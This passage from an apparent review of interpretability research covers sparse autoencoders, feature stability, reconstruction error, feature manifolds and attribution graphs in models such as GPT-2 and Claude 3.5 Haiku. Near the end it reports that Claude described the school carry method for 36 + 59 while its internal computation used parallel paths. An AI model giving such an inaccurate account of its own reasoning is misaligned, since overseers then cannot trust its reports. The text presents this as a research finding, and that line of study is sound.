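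This is probably because the SAE uses only the layer's output, and different sets of directions may rebuild that output almost equally well. The transcoder works from the layer's input, so it must also learn when each direction should appear. It had the same form as the layer it was imitating, which might have given it an unfair advantage, but it also outperformed the SAE by a wide margin with other sparsity rules and other numbers of active features. The model has only five layers, and its designers forced it to use sparse neurons, whereas an ordinary network may have no such clean set of units to recover.

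### How many features recur

For most networks, researchers have no known correct set of features to check against, but they can train the same SAE twice and compare the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired the two SAEs' features to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

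With 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, 42% were shared between runs. With about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Training more SAEs matched more of a run's features, but slowly. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features, on average, appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activity. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries of that kind had found more than 90% of features in common.

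Features that recurred were easier to interpret on average, but some of the others had good descriptions too. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages, and the two directions were almost unrelated. Anyone who trained only the second SAE might never have found the first feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

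Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to find out which features recur. For each feature i in one SAE, they counted the other SAEs that contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

pᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. These numbers look better than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because the matching rule is looser. It ignores the encoder and lets several features share a partner. More training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8%.

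Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings more often than those of stable features (39% against 11%) and phrases less often (4% against 32%). Removing some of the stable features from the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team removed more of the unstable features because they were active less often.

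Recurrence across runs also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which the interpretability scores had failed to do. On a GPT-2 with random weights, SAEs could still get high scores for their descriptions, but the share of features that recurred across runs fell sharply. A feature that recurs in nearly every run on a trained network is therefore a better candidate for something the network learned than one that only has a good description.

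It could still be the wrong unit. If the training objective rewards a particular distortion, the distortion should return with every seed.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers give an SAE more features, some of the old ones split. Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64 text became three in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with separate features for tokens that begin with a capital L and with a small l. This feature splitting is not necessarily a problem, because researchers can use the features separately or treat them as one, depending on their purpose.

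Feature absorption is harder to deal with. It occurs when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction p and "short" by a direction c, both of length 1 and at right angles, so that the activation for the word "short" is p + c. An SAE whose features matched these directions would use both at strength 1, and the penalty on total activity would be 2. But the SAE could instead give the "short" feature the direction (p + c)/√2 and switch off the "starts with S" feature whenever the word is "short". One feature at strength √2 would then rebuild the activation perfectly, with a penalty of about 1.41.

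The second solution has a lower loss, so training favours it. The S feature now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", and the same can happen with other common words.

Chanin and colleagues first showed this with four made-up features. When the features were independent, an SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the direction the SAE learned for the specific feature became a mixture of the two, and the latent for the general feature no longer responded when the specific one was present.

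They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature seemed to respond to words that start with S, and its top examples would have given a researcher little reason to doubt this. But it did not activate on "short", while a feature for that specific word did. The team asked the model for the word's first letter and ablated features one at a time. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect almost disappeared. The model was evidently still using the first-letter information, but the SAE represented it as part of the "short" feature.

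They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. Absorption might also explain why the Arabic-script feature didn't activate on the prefix "al-".

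This makes it harder to use a feature as an alarm. A feature for deceptive text could look accurate on every example a researcher reads and still fail to activate on one type of deception that has its own feature. Retraining the SAE with another seed wouldn't necessarily help, since the incentive is the same each time.

### Are there canonical units?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would approach the network's true list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and none of its members can be split into smaller parts. The variation between seeds already counts against uniqueness, and the paper presents evidence against completeness and atomicity.

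To test completeness, the team inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the new feature had added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the feature duplicated information already there, and the team could swap it for its counterparts. Both kinds were common across GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features. Smaller SAEs therefore miss some features altogether, rather than just describing them more coarsely. The next section, on reconstruction error, covers how much even the larger ones miss.

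A bigger dictionary can also be worse, because its features may be combinations of simpler ones. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

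Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts they could describe as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The parts often resembled features from smaller SAEs. So no dictionary size is obviously right, because a small dictionary leaves features out and a large one adds combinations.

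The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. A meta-SAE is also an SAE with a sparsity penalty, so its decompositions are open to the same doubts as those of the first SAE. And even if a direction can be written as a sum, the network may not use the parts separately. Later layers might respond to the Einstein direction as a unit, and its overlap with the directions for other scientists might serve some other purpose. Settling this would require testing whether later layers respond to the parts separately.

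Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, unless someone finds a better method. A later section covers one alternative, which is to divide up the network's weights instead of its activations.

### Artefacts or different descriptions?

When a feature appears in one dictionary and not in another, it may be an accident of one training run, or it may be one of several good descriptions of the same thing. We can give a position on a map by its distance north and east, or by its distance north-east and south-east. Neither pair is more correct, but someone who matched the directions one by one would conclude that the two systems had nothing in common.

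Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability is of this second type. They built an artificial case with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 almost perfectly. The directions they learned in the plane had a match in only about a quarter of the runs, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane itself. With so many features in two dimensions, many different sets of directions can represent them well enough.

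The unstable features in GPT-2 show a similar pattern. They occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions they occupy in one run also account for much of the unstable features in another run. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another.

That is suggestive, but the shared region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's, and even a random subspace of that size would capture, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length. The researchers also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

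*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested the idea more directly by translating one dictionary into another. Li trained SAEs with six different seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia 70M, and for each seed computed a table of how strongly every feature in the first layer influences every feature in the second. Li then rewrote each feature of one seed as a combination of a few features of another. These translations scored 0.57 at reconstructing the table, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a table of zeros. One-to-one matching scored only 0.22. For every pair of seeds, random combinations of equally few features scored lower than the translations, so the success doesn't come only from having a large dictionary to choose from.

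Only 20% of decoder directions had a good counterpart in a single feature of the other SAE. Most of the apparent disagreement between two seeds may therefore be a difference in how they combine the same material. But for the features active in the first SAE, the translation recovered 0.85 of the influences when it could use all of the second SAE's features, and 0.47 when it could use only the active ones. Most of the loss came from features that had narrowly missed the cutoff for being active. Two researchers using different seeds would thus see noticeably different diagrams of the same computation, even if their dictionaries can largely be translated into each other.

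A November 2026 study gives some support to the view that other features are accidents. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) expected features in crowded parts of the space to be unstable, because an SAE has more freedom in which directions it learns there. But on Pythia 70M, crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones. The recurrence was real, even though matching by direction alone could pair a feature with the wrong one of its many neighbours. The matched pairs were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches were almost uncorrelated. The team raises the possibility that the isolated features are leftovers from the random starting point.

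A low similarity score doesn't establish that, though. Liu and colleagues prove that two networks with identical features can score low on standard similarity measures if they compress those features differently. If each network compresses n features at random into m dimensions, where m is much smaller than n, the expected similarity is about m/n. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, it would be about 3%. Two SAEs trained on the same network don't have this problem because they share one set of activations, so the result matters more for comparisons between networks. Liu and colleagues also found that SAE features from different pretrained models often agreed better than the raw activations did, which is hard to explain if the features are mostly artefacts.

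So both readings are probably right about some features. We can test which one applies when a feature appears in one SAE but has no match in a second. If the two dictionaries describe the same structure, a sum of a few features from the second should be able to replace the original feature. The sum should be active on the same new inputs, and ablating either should change the output in the same way. If the feature is an accident, the best combination should approximate it no better than the best combination for a random direction approximates that direction, and changing the activations along the feature should affect the output no more than an equally large random change. Li's translations cover the geometry and the influence on the next layer, but they don't show that the translated features have the same effect on the output. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effects on the output, but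 they compared unstable features with stable ones, not with random directions.

Even a successful translation would not show whether one description fits the network better than the other. Researchers could investigate this by rotating the activations within a shared subspace and measuring the effects on later layers. If some directions had much stronger or more specific effects than others, a dictionary containing those directions would be closer to the network's own units. If all directions had similar effects, the subspace itself would be the better unit. The small transformer with known neurons would be a good place to start, because researchers could also check whether the features that fail to recur are the ones that match no neuron.

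## What do features leave out?

An SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly. Researchers usually report the size of the reconstruction error, x − x̂, as the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation, so an SAE that output x̄ every time would score 1 and a perfect one would score 0.

A small fraction of unexplained variance can still matter, because variance measures how much activations differ along a direction, not how later layers use it. Suppose an activation has two independent components. One encodes the topic and has variance 99, and the other encodes whether the sentence contains "not" and has variance 1. An SAE that keeps only the first has an FVU of 1%, but later layers that receive its reconstruction can't distinguish a claim from its denial.

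*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which SAE errors hurt a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up work, the gap disappeared when SAE errors were compared with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations. SAE errors therefore seem to lie in directions along which activations vary, and the network is more sensitive to those.

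### What the error costs in performance

To measure the cost, researchers run the network with x̂ in place of x at one layer and record the prediction loss, the average of −log P(correct next token). They usually convert it into a score:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L_clean is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero the loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero. For an SAE with 16,384 features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists losses of 2.94, 3.05 and 12.44, which give a score of 0.99.

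That looks almost perfect because the baseline is so bad. A loss of 12.44 is about what you would get by guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, so even a crude language model would recover most of the difference.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed a stricter measure, based on how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. With the SAE's reconstructions put into the model, its loss matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the older measure.

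The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. A model with a tenth of the compute then has a loss 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12 times as high. If the full model's loss is 2.00, the smaller model's is 2.24, and with a zero baseline of 13 the score is

(13 − 2.24) / (13 − 2.00) ≈ 0.98

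The 10% figure doesn't mean that features explain a tenth of GPT-4's computation, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute can already do much of what the full model does. GPT-4 with an SAE's output in place of its activations may also have quite different strengths from a smaller model with the same loss. On the other hand, the figure is for an SAE at a single layer, and errors could accumulate if SAEs replaced the activations at several layers.

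The GPT-4 result is also for a single SAE from 2024. Newer work often reports only the older score, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists scores of about 0.94 to 0.98 for SAEs with roughly 1,000 to 2,000 features active at a time. Converting these scores into a share of compute requires knowing how loss falls with compute for the models. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used the GPT-4 result to illustrate the problem. A later section covers recovered compute for methods that split up a network's weights.

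### The part that larger dictionaries don't remove

Gao and colleagues found that a curve for SAE error fitted their data better if it levelled off above zero as the dictionary grew. A large enough dictionary would eliminate the error if it came only from features that the SAE had no room for. Gao's team suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or in the extreme case plain noise, that an SAE can hardly learn.

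Engels and colleagues examined the error in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map, a single table of weights, to predict the error vector from the original activation. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This suggests that the SAEs mostly fail to represent large regions of the activation space. Larger and smaller SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

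*Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* calls the part of the error that the map could not predict "nonlinear error". In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, with the number of active features held fixed. In other layers it fell somewhat. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the paper's fitted curve levels off at 18.6% of variance unexplained, of which nonlinear error accounts for 12.2 percentage points. These figures are extrapolations that assume the trend continues for dictionaries larger than those tested.

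The nonlinear part of the error doesn't seem to consist of features that a bigger dictionary would capture. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, but improving the encoder didn't help much either. Using a slower search to choose the active features reduced the total error by 3–5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part. The nonlinear part does affect the model's predictions, since both parts raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

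Some of this error may come from the SAE rather than the network. The SAE's reconstruction is a nonlinear function of the activation, and Engels and colleagues could predict half of the nonlinear error from the reconstruction alone. "Nonlinear" describes how the error relates to the activation, so it doesn't prove that the network stores information in a nonlinear form. Attribution graphs include the unexplained remainder as "error nodes", which the next section covers.

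### Days of the week on a circle

An SAE can also rebuild something accurately and still describe it badly. It builds everything from single directions, but some concepts seem to need several dimensions at once. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If d runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, an idealised version puts each day at

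(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so the first direction alone can't distinguish them. The paper counts a structure as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together.

The researchers used SAEs to find the circles. They expected an SAE to cover such a structure with many features in similar directions, so they grouped features by direction and plotted what each group reconstructed. They found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

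To test whether models use the circles that represent days of the week, researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

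Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B solves calendar problems by adding the numbers rather than by moving around the calendar circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually produced the sum (sometimes with an extra 100) and never a month. It also gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, which are the same point on a circle of twelve months. The sums do have circular structure, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so the calendar circle was a poor guide to the algorithm.

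The circle may also represent only the seven days and not the times between them. Engels and colleagues had observed that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation slightly towards Monday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees in Llama 3.1 8B, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, a list of seven features would describe the values fairly well and leave out mainly their order.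 This may not apply to quantities like colour or length, because weekdays are already discrete.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface inside the space of activations. In one prompt, the maximum is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including its space and full stop. Claude correctly predicts a line break. Its input contains no character counts, so it has to work out the length of the current line, the maximum width, and whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

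The team started with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of the features respond to the number of characters since the last line break. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count increases, and at most counts, two of the ten are active.

They then averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe could also read the count from a single direction with an R² of 0.985, so the probe alone would have given a misleading picture of the representation. To check that Claude uses the six-dimensional space, they removed it. This had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the six coordinates with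 those for a different count changed whether Claude broke the line.

A curve that bends through six dimensions is a sensible compromise because it keeps the counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length. On a line, 150 counts with a gap of δ between neighbours would need vectors up to 150δ long, and giving each count its own direction would use many dimensions. Several attention heads build the curve together, using the number of tokens since the last line break, an average token length of about four characters, and a correction for unusually long or short tokens.

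The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which Claude represents on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one table of weights and an earlier token's vector by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much attention the earlier token gets. To see why rotation helps, put a count i at angle θi on a circle and a width k at angle θk, where θ is a small fixed angle. Their dot product is

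cos(θ(k − i))

This is highest when k = i, which is too late, because the line is already full. But if the head's weights rotate the count by an additional angle θε, the product becomes

cos(θ(k − i − ε))

The product now peaks when ε characters remain, and the same rotation works for every line width. If a single number represented each quantity, the product would be proportional to i × k, which has no such peak.

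Claude's curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this. Each head aligns the character count with a slightly larger line width, so it attends strongly to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches. One head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together produce a distinct output for each distance. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a position before a line break scored higher than a position not followed by one 91% of the time.

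The account also suggested a way to disrupt the model. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it and the model failed to predict the line break. Of the 180 character pairs they tested, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that substantially disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters.

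### What the features show and what the curve adds

The features showed the team which quantities to look for and where. The team had first used only probes and patching, and made little progress because they were testing for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. The features separated the current count from the line width and showed that the width is represented at the line-break tokens. The team could also see which features influenced the decision on one prompt.

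But the list doesn't show that ten of its entries are values of one quantity. The strongest connection into one of the rotating heads was between "current count 35–50" and "previous line 40–60 characters". Each pair of count and width features has its own connection strength, and a table of these strengths would in principle contain the effect of the rotation. However, a reader would have to put the features in order before noticing that one rule explains the whole table. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax", meaning that the feature description may be true but is needlessly complicated. The geometry also helped them predict correctly, after finding one rotating head, that there had to be others, because a single head's output couldn't have enough curvature.

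### Are features still a good local description?

Defenders of features can reply that any smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so features can describe it piece by piece. Here, the ten features reproduce the 150 averages closely, with mild kinks near the feature directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) raised the worry that larger dictionaries might keep dividing a curve more finely and neglect rarer features. That didn't happen here. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, although some features also split according to line width.

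The local description is less useful for intervening on the model and for labelling features. To change the count from 42 to 60, you have to lower some features and raise others in the right proportions, because raising just one would take the activation off the curve. Gurnee and colleagues therefore replaced all six coordinates together. The features were also hard to identify from ordinary examples, in which dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only on synthetic text with controlled line widths. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) also report failures of automatic descriptions for position features in open models.

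The line-break features may also be unusually tidy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as temperature, colour and years. The SAEs preserved the curves but spread each one over many overlapping features, many more than the curve had dimensions. For years, some features responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade, so nobody would recognise a timeline from one of these features alone.

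The geometric approach requires someone to know which quantity to vary. That is easy for the number of characters in a line but much harder for an abstract concept. Bhalla and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by grouping features according to which ones are active together and which rarely are. Their method recovered known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still regard it as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups unreliable.

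## How are features linked into circuits, and what have the circuits shown?

A list of the features active on a prompt doesn't explain the output, because it leaves out which features influenced which others. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced methods for finding these connections. Earlier circuits mostly consisted of attention heads and neurons, many of which do several unrelated jobs, so researchers could learn that a head mattered without learning what it contributed. A circuit made of describable features is easier to understand and edit. In a technique named SHIFT, a person looks through the features a classifier uses and ablates those irrelevant to its task, such as gender features in a classifier that should recognise people's professions. This helped a classifier generalise better. The team also automated the search for circuits and found thousands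 of them.

MLP layers make such circuits hard to trace. A typical SAE feature combines many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the activations of two features. Raising a from 0 to 1 then raises the neuron's output by 1 if b is 1, but has no effect if b is 0.

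Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) proposed to get around this with transcoders, which replace a whole MLP layer, so the circuit diagram no longer includes that layer's neurons. If an earlier feature s adds the direction dₛ to the residual stream, and a later feature t reads the stream with the weights eₜ, the direct connection between them has strength dₛ · eₜ. This strength is the same for every input, and only the activity of s varies. They trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

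### Replacing the MLP layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, the activities aₖ of that layer's features and the predicted MLP output ŷₖ are

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

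ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

Eₖ contains the encoder weights at layer k, and Dⱼₖ contains the directions that features from layer j write at layer k. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

Cross-layer transcoders are useful mainly because they shorten paths. Networks often amplify the same information layer after layer, and ordinary transcoders then produce a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one such chain had seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. But it may also collapse steps that the network really takes, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates in a toy model. The next section discusses this problem.

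A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases couldn't inflate the score. Still, a model that disagrees with the original half the time is an unreliable basis for explaining any particular output.

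The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original network and copy its attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each earlier position) and the factors by which it rescales its vectors. They then add back whatever part of each MLP output the transcoder failed to reproduce. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

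### From activities to a graph

With the attention patterns and scaling factors frozen, the influence of one feature on another is linear. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, each input token and the likeliest output tokens. It also has error nodes, which stand for the parts the transcoder missed. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activity of s, and w(s→t) is the amount by which t's input changes for each unit of that activity. If both features are at the same position in the text, a direct path contributes dₛ · eₜ to w. If an attention head carries the information from an earlier position, that path contributes α(Mdₛ) · eₜ, where α is the frozen attention weight and M is the table of weights that the head applies to the vectors it moves. The full w adds up all such paths that don't pass through another feature.

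The edges into a feature add up to its input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature receives an edge from a Texas feature with activity 3 and w = 0.5, and another from a "say a capital" feature with activity 2 and w = 0.4. An error node contributes 0.2. The total is 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.5. If the threshold is 1, the input exceeds it and the feature is active at 2.5. We can trace 2.3 of this to the two features, but we can't trace the other 0.2 past the error node, because error nodes have no edges leading into them.

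Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and put the results in a table N. The total influence of each node on every other is then

B = N + N² + N³ + …

The first term covers direct connections, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the strongest edges between them. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges, though the graph can still have hundreds of nodes.

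In the last simplification, researchers manually group related features into "supernodes". On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters here, so the researchers group the three together. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the kinds of group they needed. The tidy diagrams in their papers therefore depend on human judgement about which features belong together and what to leave out.

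Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers test it by intervening in the original model. They usually multiply the activity of a whole group of features by a negative number and see how later features and the output change. Some of these tests are easy to pass. If A raises B in the graph, B raises C, and C raises the probability of a word, then inhibiting A is almost certain to lower B, because the intervention uses the same frozen connections as the graph. Whether C and the word's probability also change is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well beyond their natural range to change the output, and they typically reported the layer at which an intervention had the greatest effect. The tests can therefore confirm the broad structure of a graph, but they are much weaker evidence for the size of each edge.

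### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. Their introductory prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". We can't tell from the answer alone whether Claude first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

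The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" features together then promote "say Austin". Direct edges also run from Dallas to Austin.

When the team inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features instead, Claude gave completions that weren't capitals. We would expect these results if one path identifies the state and another specifies the kind of answer to give.

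The researchers got stronger evidence by replacing one state's features with another's. They changed "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt and recorded which features represented California. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". The text still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this answer. The later steps must be able to use whichever state the middle features represent. Similar swaps worked with places other than US states, though some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

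The features therefore revealed an intermediate step, Texas, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes on the unedited prompt.

Other researchers can now repeat these analyses on open models. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs, and a public library supports models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Hanna and Ameisen note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that circuits for two-step questions in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B look similar to Claude's.

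### Adding 36 and 59

Claude also answers 36 + 59 correctly, and again more than one method could produce the answer. It could have memorised the sum, or it could add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens, as children learn to do.

In the attribution graph, the work splits into parallel paths. One handles the rough size of the numbers. A feature for adding "something near 57" feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which in turn promotes a sum near 92. Another path handles only the last digits. It combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 and promotes a sum ending in 5. Neither result is enough alone, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. (The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

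The features that combine two digits work like entries in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for needing them. Suppose a feature's input is u(x) + v(y), where x and y are the numbers to add, and any constant is part of u. Could one feature detect every pair that adds up to 5? It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

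If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. With a threshold of zero, the feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add to 4 and 6. An intermediate step is therefore necessary. The table features provide it by detecting particular combinations, which later features can combine into sums.

Arithmetic also let the researchers check their labels unusually well, because they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Earlier, working from ordinary text, they had thought a feature for "6 + 9" detected sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues wonder how much worse such mistakes must be for features related to refusals, where nobody can list every case.

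Inhibiting the last-digit features on either input number suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact. Inhibiting the rough-size features had the reverse effect. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the last place would have given 92. The evidence that the paths are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how the interventions change the last digit.

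When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. But when they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. The graph showed that Claude's explanation did not match its calculation. The researchers could not have learned this from the correct answer and plausible explanation alone. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to calculate them through a separate process.

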